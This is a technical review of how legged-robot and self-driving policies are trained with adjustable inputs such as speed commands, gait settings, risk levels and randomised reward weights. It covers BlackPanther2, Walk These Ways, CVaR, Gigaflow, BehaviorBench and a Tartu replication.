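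Tao and colleagues widened the range of speed commands in two stages for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg robot built for sprinting. The top forward command rose from 1 to 6 m/s in the first stage and reached 12 m/s in the second. They also kept each new command within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, because a random command could otherwise require a stationary robot to sprint immediately. If the reward for matching such a command is large, the robot lunges and falls. If it is small, the robot learns to stand still to avoid the penalties for moving badly.

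When the researchers instead drew commands at random from the whole range, the robot's top speed in simulation fell from 12.4 to 11.0 m/s, and it pitched and rolled 45% more by their measure. A fixed limit of between 2 and 4 m/s per second on how fast the command could change made training collapse.

A policy trained to run fast can lose accuracy at lower speeds. In *Learning Agility and Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Curricular Hindsight Reinforcement Learning* (2023), errors rose sharply above 3 m/s for the policy trained without the paper's curriculum method. Policies trained with other curricula stayed stable at high speeds but followed commands of 1 to 2 m/s less accurately, which tests at top speed alone would not have shown.

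### Commanded and achieved speed

When Margolis and colleagues commanded the Mini Cheetah to run at 6.0 m/s, it reached 5.46 m/s in simulation but averaged 3.81 m/s in reality. Its policy included a module that inferred properties such as ground friction and the robot's load from recent movements. Without the module, the robot reached 5.07 m/s in simulation and 2.49 m/s in reality. The researchers could not say how much of the gap between simulation and reality came from wrong values for motor strength or friction and how much came from physics that the simulator left out.

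Near the top of the range, raising the command may bring little extra speed. *HACL* (Mishra, Raj and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2022 grid curriculum in simulation and found that raising the command from 6 to 7 m/s increased the robot's actual speed only from 5.45 to 5.70 m/s. The paper's own curriculum chooses new commands using a network that takes into account how well the robot did on earlier ones. With this curriculum, the robot reached 6.0 m/s at the lower command and 6.7 m/s at the higher one.

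Most of this improvement did not carry over to real robots. In a comparison of published top speeds, Tao and colleagues listed 4.1 m/s outdoors for the method of Mishra and colleagues and 3.9 m/s for the 2022 method. The comparison is rough because the robots differed, but a gain of about 1 m/s in simulation corresponded to a gain of 0.2 m/s on real robots.

BlackPanther2 came much closer to its simulated speed, reaching 11.65 m/s outdoors and 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. Tao and colleagues attribute this largely to a better model of the motors. The faster a motor turns, the less torque it can produce, because the rotation uses up some of the available voltage. A simulator that ignores this lets the policy learn to run with torque that the real motors can't deliver. When they trained a policy without this limit and tested it in a simulator that included it, the top speed fell from 12.4 to 11.0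 m/s and the body became less steady. Training with a wide range of commands is therefore of little use if the simulated robot is stronger than the real one.

A robot also has trouble following a commanded speed when it can't measure its own. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes Bolt, a small two-legged robot that can't directly measure its forward or sideways speed. Bolt generally moved in the commanded direction, but it drifted more as the commands became faster. The researchers attribute the drift to the missing measurement, which left the policy with no direct way to detect and correct its error.

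Even within the training range, a robot may match a commanded speed only approximately. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a policy controlled a simulated humanoid for 1,024 runs of 30 seconds. The humanoid's speed was typically off by 0.46 m/s, and it fell in 2.1% of the runs. That speed error would hardly matter in a sprint, but it would be large for a robot walking beside a person at 1 m/s.

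### Limits on the commands

The simplest way to find the fastest usable speed command is to keep raising it until the robot fails, as the researchers who tested Bolt did, in steps of 0.1 m/s, until it fell. This finds the limit on one surface, but the limit may be lower on others. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* reports that the robot could not accurately follow commands above 1 m/s on stairs and other complex terrain, so the researchers set a separate limit for each type of terrain during training. They removed these limits when testing the real robot, and it still followed some commands beyond those it had trained on, but this does not guarantee that it can follow any particular command.

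Operators can also restrict the commands at run time. As a safety measure, the humanoid in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) normally accepts forward speeds of up to 1.0 m/s. An operator must switch on a fast mode to reach 3.0 m/s, although the same policy handles both ranges.

A humanoid running towards a staircase needs to slow below its commanded speed, and an operator may not know by how much. The robot in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) uses depth cameras to choose a suitable speed for an obstacle, then returns to the commanded speed. The command is therefore closer to a preferred speed than a strict instruction. Someone measuring the robot's response curve would need to test flat ground and obstacles separately, because the robot is meant to slow down for stairs.

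A robot's type of movement can also change abruptly as its speed changes smoothly. The policy in *ReLoco* (2026) makes a humanoid stand, walk or run without a separate setting for the type of movement, and running appears at a command of about 1.6 m/s. The researchers gave running commands only for straight-ahead movement, between 1.6 and 2.5 m/s. The robot moved outdoors under random commands for about 10 minutes without falling, but this is little evidence of how well it runs while turning.

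### Choosing how the robot walks

A commanded speed leaves open how the robot should move its legs. Two policies can walk equally well on flat ground, one with low, quick steps and the other with high, slow ones, but only the second may be able to climb stairs. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a single policy that lets an operator choose between such gaits. In addition to the speed commands, it takes eight numbers:

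- three timing offsets between the feet, which produce gaits such as trotting and bounding
- the number of steps per second, from 1.5 to 4
- the height of the body, from 10 to 45 cm
- the pitch of the body, up to 0.4 radians forwards or backwards
- the width of the stance, from 5 to 45 cm
- the height to which the feet swing.

During training, Margolis and Agrawal multiplied the reward for following the speed command by a factor that shrank as the robot's movements moved further from these settings. The total stayed positive, so the robot always gained from moving at the right speed and never did better by ending an episode early to escape the penalties. They also changed the settings within episodes, which prepared the policy for changes during use.

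The settings can easily conflict with the speed command. For example, a reward for keeping the left and right feet a fixed distance apart would penalise fast turns, which require the feet to move sideways. Margolis and Agrawal instead used an established formula for where the feet should land, which adjusts the requested stance to the robot's speed and gait.

The policy was trained only on flat ground, and a human pilot then adjusted the settings in new surroundings. With a high foot swing, the robot climbed stairs and kerbs without tripping. With its body lowered, it crawled under a bar 22 cm above the ground. A wide stance helped it stay upright when someone shoved it. None of these settings was best everywhere. A quick gait that worked for sprinting on slippery ground failed when the robot was shoved, and a slower gait that worked on stairs failed in the slippery sprint.

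The researchers also tested the robot on simulated platforms up to 16 cm high. When trotting, it lasted for 88% of the maximum episode length on average, compared with 83% for a policy trained without gait settings. It lasted for 82% when bounding or pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together, so the gait settings helped only if the operator chose a suitable gait.

The gait settings also let the operator save energy, although training did not directly reward low power use. At 1 m/s, trotting used 24 watts of mechanical power, compared with 35 watts for the policy without gait settings. At 3 m/s, the difference was small, at 98 watts compared with 102. However, the adjustable policy was worse at sprinting on flat ground, especially when it also had to turn quickly. The required gaits ruled out some movements that the other policy used at those speeds.

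### Setting a risk level

A speed command doesn't specify how much risk a robot should take. Suppose a robot can follow a long path for a certain return of 6, or take a shortcut. On the shortcut, it has a 0.9 probability of getting 10 and a 0.1 probability of falling and getting −10. The shortcut's average return is 8, so an ordinary policy would take it, but an owner who can't afford to replace a broken robot might prefer the long path.

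A risk level can express this preference. One common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Formally, for a random return $Z$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the return at position $u$ when all outcomes are in order from worst to best. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of $\alpha$ are more cautious.

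For the long path, CVaR is 6 at every $\alpha$. For the shortcut, the worst tenth of outcomes are all falls, so CVaR is −10 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less. Above that, the worst fraction contains all the falls and some of the successes, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.1 \times (-10) + (\alpha - 0.1) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

| Fraction $\alpha$ | CVaR of the shortcut | CVaR of the long path | Better choice |
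|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Shortcut |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 6 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6 | Long path |
| 0.1 | −10 | 6 | Long path |

The preference switches at $\alpha = 0.5$. As with reward weights, the best behaviour can change in one jump while the setting varies smoothly. In this example, a user who lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.6 would see no change.

Raising the penalty for a fall could produce the same switch. If a fall gave −30 instead of −10, the shortcut's average return would also be 6. However, the designer has to set a penalty for each kind of accident, whereas a risk level applies to every outcome that lowers the return, including a robot getting stuck or arriving very late. The risk level has no effect when every action has a certain outcome, because the average of the worst tenth of outcomes is then the same as the overall average.

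To train a policy with an adjustable risk level, the designer usually replaces the value function with a network that predicts the whole distribution of returns. For the shortcut, it might predict 20 equally likely returns, two of −10 and 18 of 10. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the action's value in training would be the average of the lowest five, which is 2. Drawing a new $\alpha$ for each episode and giving it to the networks as an input lets one policy learn to act at many risk levels.

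*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) describes navigation agents that could see only part of their surroundings and could change their risk measure without retraining. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) applies a related method to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A single parameter made it walk more cautiously or more daringly, in simulation and on the real robot, without further adjusting the reward.

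However, the number may not control exactly the risk it is named after. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that a common training method can fail to optimise CVaR. At each step, the method chooses the action with the best CVaR for the remaining return, but these choices don't necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole episode.

To see why, suppose in the same example that half of all episodes end early with a return of 20, and the other half reach the choice between the two paths. If the user sets $\alpha = 0.4$, the shortcut has a CVaR of $10 - 2/0.4 = 5$ at the choice, so the stepwise method takes the long path. The worst 40% of all episodes then have an average return of 6.

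If the robot always took the shortcut instead, 5% of all episodes would end in a fall and 45% would return 10. The worst 40% would consist of all the falls and most of these successes, with an average of

$$\frac{0.05 \times (-10) + 0.35 \times 10}{0.4} = 7.5.$$

The shortcut is therefore better by the user's own measure. Only the worse half of episodes reach the choice, so the worst 40% of all episodes are the worst 80% of those that reach it. The stepwise method should use a fraction of 0.8 at the choice, but it still uses 0.4, which makes it too cautious.

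A designer could instead define risk step by step, applying CVaR to the value of each next state and working backwards from the end. Lim and Malik showed that the common method can also fail to optimise this measure. Their modified method produced policies with better CVaR in their experiments. A setting of 0.1 may therefore make a robot more cautious without giving it the best possible average result over its worst tenth of episodes. To check, a user has to run many complete episodes and average the results of the worst ones.

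Very cautious settings are also hard to train and test because they depend on rare events. Out of 1,000 episodes, only 50 contribute to an estimate of CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. The simulator also has to include the relevant dangers. If its floors are never slippery, the policy can't learn from slipping, and the robot may cross ice too fast even at the most cautious setting.

### Scaling a learned change to the network

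All these policies take their setting as an input. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, instead adjust the network's parameters. They started with a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and wanted it to carry objects higher. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the objects by only about 2 mm.

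They kept the original parameters $W$ fixed and used reinforcement learning to find a small change, $\Delta W$, that raised the carrying height. The user then picks a scale $\alpha$, unrelated to the risk level above, and runs the model with parameters $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ applies the full learned change.

At full strength, one such change raised the carrying height by 65 mm on the two tasks used in training, but cut the model's success rate on eight other tasks from 96% to 54%. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and no retraining, the arm still carried objects 32 mm higher, and success on the other tasks recovered to 93%.

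This method makes it easy to add a control to a finished model, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original behaviour exactly. But the model gets no training at the intermediate settings, whereas a policy with a control input can train across its whole range. Applying 60% of the change gave about half of the extra height, so the response is also not proportional. Tcheng and Zhu tested the method only on carrying height, in simulation, with one training run per configuration.

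## Simulated drivers whose caution is an input

Gigaflow, the traffic simulator of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, trains a driving policy among other drivers that react to it and to each other. It does this by self-play, with copies of the policy controlling every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. Each copy takes its own reward weights as input, so one may drive cautiously while another runs red lights.

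The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. Every 0.3 seconds, each road user picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with one in sideways acceleration. Each road user observes the nearby road, the traffic lights and up to 20 other road users. The trained system has six million parameters, half in the policy and half in the value network that helps train it.

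### The reward weights and their ranges

At the start of each episode, every road user receives ten random numbers as control inputs. All values within a range are equally likely.

| Event or behaviour | Effect on the reward | Random inputs and their ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | How close the driver must get: 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | Weight: 0 to 3 |
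| Leaving the road | −weight | Weight: 0 to 3 |
| Harsh acceleration, cornering or jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | −weight for each limit exceeded | Weight: 0 to 0.1 |
| Facing or driving against the lane's direction | Penalty over time | Weight: 0.00025 to 0.025; extra weight on speed: 0 to 1 |
| Distance from the preferred position in the lane | Penalty over time | Weight: 0.00025 to 0.0075; preferred position: −0.5 to 0.5 from the centre |
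| Reversing | Penalty over time | Weight: 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | Weight: 0 to 1 |

A small reward for moving forward and a tiny penalty for time have fixed weights. According to the paper's text, there are 12 reward inputs, but its table gives ranges for only these ten. Eight of the ten are reward weights. The other two are the preferred lane position, which is a setpoint, and the goal distance, which determines how precisely the driver must follow its route.

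The policy also receives its vehicle's size and limits on speed and acceleration, which vary between episodes too. A vehicle can be as small as 0.8 by 0.8 metres, to represent a pedestrian, or as long as 7 metres.

A driver with a collision weight of zero is still penalised for crashing. At 10 m/s, the penalty is 1 point when the weight is 0 and 4 points when it is 3. At 1 m/s, the penalties are 0.1 and 3.1 points. The weight therefore makes the greatest relative difference in slow traffic, where a driver with a low weight risks only a small penalty by nudging into a gap.

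Changes to the red-light weight probably have the most effect when the weight is near zero. Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so waiting 10 seconds, or about 33 steps, reduces the value of a goal by about 3%. For a driver with one goal left, a weight of 0.1 should be enough to make waiting worthwhile, and raising it to 1 should change little. This rough calculation ignores the smaller parts of the reward.

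A two-minute wait would reduce the goal's value by about a third, so more drivers would gain by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds during training to avoid teaching the policy to run them. In tests, the policy also waited at much longer lights. They attribute this to its reactive design, since it has no memory and can't track how long it has waited.

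### Why drivers can't see each other's weights

Each driver sees its own weights but not those of others. With a single fixed reward, every driver in self-play would have the same priorities, and the policy could learn habits that work only among copies of itself. For example, it could learn to pull out in front of other cars because they always brake.

Suppose pulling out gains 0.2 points if the approaching car brakes and loses 3 if it doesn't. Among copies that always brake, the policy should pull out every time. If one approaching driver in ten doesn't brake, the average result is $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 3 = -0.12$, so the policy should wait or watch for signs that the other car is slowing. Random weights create this uncertainty because a driver with a collision weight of 3 looks the same from outside as one with a weight of 0.

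Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some drivers unreliable. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at arbitrary moments. The researchers left these drivers' experience out of the training data so the policy would learn to cope with their mistakes without learning to make them.

The resulting traffic is still less varied than real traffic. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's road users share the same physics and way of choosing destinations, so a simulated pedestrian moves like a very small car. SHRED's self-play method gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and destinations.

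### How well the policy drove

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that training costs less than \$5 per million km, which puts the full run at under \$8,000.

They then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses long routes with scripted hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes based on recorded traffic. All scores are out of 100.

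| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier method listed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In 42% of the collisions, the policy's car was already colliding with something, typically a pedestrian, when the scene began. In another 56%, the benchmark's simulated cars made a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the policy's path. The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves because the benchmark reports only separate measures.

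*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner using simple rules for following lanes and checking for collisions scores 92.1 on the same nuPlan scenes. The Gigaflow policy scores less than two points higher, which is weak evidence that it is better at negotiating with traffic.

In a longer test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues filled each world with 50 cars and gave them the same cautious settings. They set the weights for collisions, red lights and leaving the road to their maximums, and did the same for both lane-direction inputs. The comfort weight was 0.05, the centring weight 0.00375 and the reversing weight 0.005. The preferred offset from the lane centre was zero, and the goal distance was 10 metres.

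The cars averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but this comparison favours the policy. Its cars shared the road only with equally careful copies, and they didn't have to interpret data from cameras or other sensors. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, restored normal traffic lights and let the cars make 15 decisions a second. Each car treated itself as 10 cm larger on every side.

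The settings in this test lie at a corner of the training range. If the draws are independent, only about one driver in 100,000 gets values in the top tenth of the range for all five maximised inputs. But Gigaflow simulates around 3 million drivers at once, so about 30 would be near that corner at any moment. A smaller training run with ten inputs would include far fewer drivers with such combinations.

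### Which inputs changed the driving

These tests measured how well the policy drove, but not what each weight did. To study the weights, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of inputs and ran the policy through the same nuPlan scenes with each set. They grouped similar paths together and looked for the input that best predicted which group a path belonged to. They then fixed that input and repeated the process until they had identified six inputs.

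The preferred lane position had the strongest influence, followed by the goal distance, the lane-centring weight, the comfort weight and the two inputs for lane direction. Some effects are easy to interpret. With a high centring weight, the policy avoided changing lanes even when staying in lane slowed its progress. With a low weight on lane direction, it would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

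The weights on collisions and red lights, which a user would associate with caution, are not among the six. They may still matter, because a driver might take the same path through most scenes and behave differently only in a rare conflict. The researchers report that lowering the red-light weight made the policy more willing to run red lights. But a user can't predict from a ranking of influences how many collisions to expect at a weight of 1 rather than 2.

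### BehaviorBench and its three driving profiles

Distelzweig and colleagues used random reward weights to create varied traffic for BehaviorBench, a benchmark released in May 2026. They trained a small policy by self-play with ten control inputs, nine with the same ranges as in Gigaflow. Their simulator has no traffic lights, so they replaced the red-light weight with a maximum arrival speed of 3 to 30 m/s. A driver earns the reward for reaching its goal only if it arrives below this speed.

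They then chose three sets of inputs to represent different driving styles:

| Input | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum arrival speed (m/s) | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Goal distance (m) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on leaving the road | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Weight on lane direction | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Extra weight on speed against the lane | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
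| Lane-centring weight | 0.00025 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 |
| Preferred position in lane | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversing weight | 0.00025 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 |

Cautious has the same collision weight as Normal, because Normal already uses the highest value from training. Cautious instead requires slower arrivals, smoother driving and closer attention to lanes. Nine of its ten inputs are at one end of their training ranges.

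To check the profiles, the researchers let each control one car among vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Under this model, a car speeds up towards a desired speed unless it gets too close to the car ahead. The Aggressive profile reached its goal most often, but it also collided most often and drove least comfortably. The Cautious profile reached its goal least often and collided slightly more often than Normal.

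The researchers suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can cause dangerous situations. Normal and Cautious differ in seven inputs, so the test can't show which of them caused the extra collisions. Still, the results show that a user who switches from Normal to Cautious to avoid crashes may get slightly more of them.

Distelzweig and colleagues also measured how well different planners, the programs that choose a car's path, coped with each kind of traffic. A planner scored zero for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. Otherwise, its score depended on comfort and how well it kept to its lane. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 1,000 scenes that the researchers chose for their complicated interactions.

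| Planner | Aggressive traffic | Normal traffic | Cautious traffic | Self-play traffic | Recorded human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 19.6 | 19.2 | 12.4 | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| PDM, which picks the best of several rule-based plans | 34.0 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| SMART, trained on human driving | 34.9 | 33.2 | 21.5 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Plain self-play policy | 58.4 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 59.5 | 38.8 |
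| PDM combined with the self-play policy | 64.0 | 61.1 | 47.6 | 59.4 | 41.7 |

Of the three profiles, Cautious produced the hardest traffic for every planner, including on another 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. Cars that keep yielding can block the road, which is especially difficult for PDM because it can't change lanes. The simulator also removes cars once they reach their goals, so slow cars probably stay in the way longer.

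### Overfitting to copies of oneself

The plain self-play policy in the table had a fixed reward and took no weights as input. It scored 59.5 among copies of itself and 38.8 among recorded human drivers. These scores alone don't prove that it had overfitted to its training opponents, because the Intelligent Driver Model, which doesn't learn, also got its highest score in self-play traffic.

Collision rates are stronger evidence. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy at intermediate stages of a 100-billion-step training run. It caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but at least about ten times as many among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. The collision rate among those cars did not steadily improve with more training. The gap was even larger for a policy with a more detailed reward that included comfort and lane-keeping.

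The researchers consider Gigaflow's random weights an effective remedy, but their comparison shows only the problem, because it included no policy trained with random weights. Random weights may also be insufficient in smaller training runs. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a replication based on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, reports that its policies relied too much on other vehicles' cooperation even though they received random weights.

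Distelzweig and colleagues also raise two objections to Gigaflow's approach, one of which is the amount of training it needs. They trained their own policy with ten inputs in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, using a tenth of Gigaflow's training steps, so adjustable driving is possible with much less training. Their results don't establish whether so little training can also match Gigaflow's robustness.

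They also object that designers must now choose the distribution from which training draws the weights, instead of the weights themselves. For example, training used collision weights only up to 3, so the Normal and Cautious profiles had to share that value. A designer who wanted a higher one would have to retrain the policy or trust it outside its training range. Within the range, however, trying a new style requires only a new test. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the inputs automatically by finding those that best reproduce the driving of an ideal human driver.

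### Adding a little human driving

Even a policy that copes with many opponents may drive in ways that people find strange. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Self-play would not correct this if all the other cars did the same. Gigaflow's reward, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe as minimal, discourages such habits, but Cornelisse and colleagues object that this took nine individually tuned reward terms.

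Cornelisse and colleagues used a simpler reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a second policy, the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained the main policy by self-play with an added penalty for differing from the anchor. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right],$$

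where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the main policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when both policies give every action the same probability. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise drives on. The divergence is 0.37 if the main policy brakes half the time, and 1.76 if it brakes only a tenth of the time. The main policy can still depart from human habits, but only where this brings enough extra reward.

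The researchers tested the policies among recorded human drivers. With 30 minutes of human data, the rate of at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

This is good evidence that a little human data helps a policy with a very simple reward. It doesn't show that human data works better than random weights, because the comparison didn't include a policy with Gigaflow's reward or its variety of drivers. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the policy's car. Gigaflow's policy scored 0.62 on a measure of how realistically simulated traffic moves, ahead of several models trained on human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues themselves suggest combining self-play with recorded data.

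The two methods also serve different purposes. The anchor pulls the policy towards typical human driving but doesn't let the user adjust the driving style. *SPACeR* (2025) also guides self-play towards human behaviour, but it uses a large model trained on human driving instead of an anchor based on half an hour of data.

### Using driving styles to improve training

Random weights can be useful in training even if the final user never changes them. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used them in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* to train a teacher policy that, like Gigaflow's policy, reads exact positions from the simulator. A larger network then learned to reproduce the teacher's driving from simulated camera images, and the researchers adapted that network to real images. The teacher's varied driving styles exposed it to varied traffic, which the researchers say made it more robust.

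Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, used different styles to repair specific failures. They started with a policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps with random weights. Most of its remaining failures were timeouts, in which it kept waiting for a gap or got stuck behind other cars. More self-play often repeated the same mistake. Their method returns to an earlier point in a failed drive and tries again with different settings:

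1. Use the value network's estimates to choose where to restart. If the estimate peaked at 0.9 and fell to 0.1 at the failure, for example, the method might choose the last saved moment at which it was at least 0.5.
2. Restore that moment and drive on with the original settings, then with each of five styles: Cautious, Normal, Aggressive and the midpoints between neighbouring profiles. The destination, deadline and maximum arrival speed stay the same.
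3. Keep a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident than it did under the original settings.
4. Repeat the best retry with new random draws, to check that it didn't succeed by luck.
5. Train the policy to imitate the successful driving while it receives the settings intended for normal use.

The third step prevents a car from solving its problem by forcing another car off the road. The fifth lets the policy learn to drive boldly where that helped, without becoming aggressive everywhere. An Aggressive setting alone would also make the policy accept more collisions.

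This repair stage used 1 billion steps, or 1% as many as the original training. Wei and colleagues report the best BehaviorBench scores so far in all eight kinds of traffic, on both the interactive and the random scenes. The repair improved the policy under the Cautious, Normal and Aggressive profiles, and it balanced safety and progress better than further self-play or a switch to a more aggressive style did.

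The repair can also make the same ten numbers produce bolder driving in situations where the policy used to wait, so users would need to measure the response curves again.

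## A replication that measured what each driving setting did

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ranked Gigaflow's inputs by their influence on a car's path but did not report how often cars crashed or left the road at each setting. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu measured those rates for their own policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They rebuilt Gigaflow's approach in an existing simulator, PufferDrive, and eventually want to run a policy on a real car in Tartu.

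### Differences from Gigaflow

| | Gigaflow | Tartu policies |
|---|---|---|
| Roads in training | 136 km of lanes on eight synthetic maps | 436 km of lanes in one real city |
| Parameters | 6 million | About 600,000 |
| Simulated driving experience | 9,500 years | 57 or 630 years |
| Random variation in throttle and steering | Visible to the policy | Hidden from the policy |
| Limit on cornering | Fixed cap on sideways acceleration | Random tyre friction, hidden from the policy |

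Sisask and colleagues trained two networks for 8 to 10 days each on a single graphics processor. The simpler one ran faster, so it gathered 630 years of driving. The other, a Transformer that receives its settings through FiLM, gathered 57 years. Using larger networks made little difference in early experiments. The researchers measured the effects of the settings only for the Transformer.

The simulator makes each car respond a little differently by multiplying every steering and acceleration command by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. A car also slides wide if it enters a bend too fast for its tyres. The policy can't observe any of this, so it has to drive in a way that works for the whole range of cars. Policies trained without the random factors steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

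Each driver receives eight random control inputs: six reward weights and, as in Gigaflow, a preferred lane position and a goal distance. Reaching a waypoint always earns 0.25 points, and a route has up to eight of them. A collision with another vehicle costs

$$C_{\text{collision}}\,(1 + 0.1v),$$

where $C_{\text{collision}}$ is the collision weight, between 0 and 1, and $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. Hitting the edge of the road costs the same amount with its own weight. At 10 m/s, a crash costs 0.2 points at a weight of 0.1, which is less than one waypoint earns, and 2 points at a weight of 1, which is as much as a full route earns. At a weight of zero it costs nothing, whereas Gigaflow's drivers always lose something for a crash at speed. If the weight is 0.5 or more, the crash also ends the drive, so the driver loses all the reward it could still have collected.

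### How driving changed with the weights

Drivers with a low off-road weight hit the edge of the road much more often than others. The number of hits fell as the weight rose to about 0.25, but stayed almost the same over the remaining three quarters of the range. Sisask and colleagues suggest that even a small penalty deters drivers because they gain little by hitting the edge. There was no further drop even at 0.5, where hitting the edge starts to end the drive.

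Collisions depend on the collision weights of both drivers. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a weight below 0.1. Pairs in which both were below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs on the road but 8% of collisions. The table fills in the remaining shares, assuming that the 49% includes the 8%. The shares of pairs follow from the random draws, which give one driver in ten a weight below 0.1.

| Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate relative to the average pair |
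|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

On these figures, a driver with a collision weight below 0.1 has about 3.6 times as many collisions as a driver with a higher weight. Drivers below 0.1 make up a tenth of all drivers but are involved in about 29% of the other drivers' collisions. When one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference unless it was also very low. The researchers suggest that one driver can do only so much to prevent a crash. The response curve for a car's collision weight would therefore depend on how careful the surrounding drivers are.

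The preferred lane position had the most predictable effect. This setting ranged from 30 cm left of the lane's centre to 30 cm right, and cars stayed close to the requested position across most of that range. They fell short near the right-hand limit, probably because some lanes left too little room beside the edge of the road.

These results come from events the researchers logged during the last 10% of training, not from a controlled test. The policy was still learning, and the other settings varied from driver to driver. The simulator drew each setting independently, so the other settings shouldn't distort the curves. But each curve is an average over all of them, so it can't show, for example, what the off-road weight does when every other weight is at its maximum. The researchers plotted only three of the eight inputs and left out the weight on red lights.

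### Driving with every weight at its maximum

For their benchmark tests, Sisask and colleagues set all six weights to the highest values used in training. The table compares the Transformer with Gigaflow's policy on the three sets of CARLA routes. The driving score is out of 100, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Routes and policy | Driving score | Red-light violation rate | Stop-sign violation rate | Vehicle collision rate |
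|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test routes, Tartu | 29 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Official test routes, Gigaflow | 93 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| LAV, Tartu | 17 | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| LAV, Gigaflow | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
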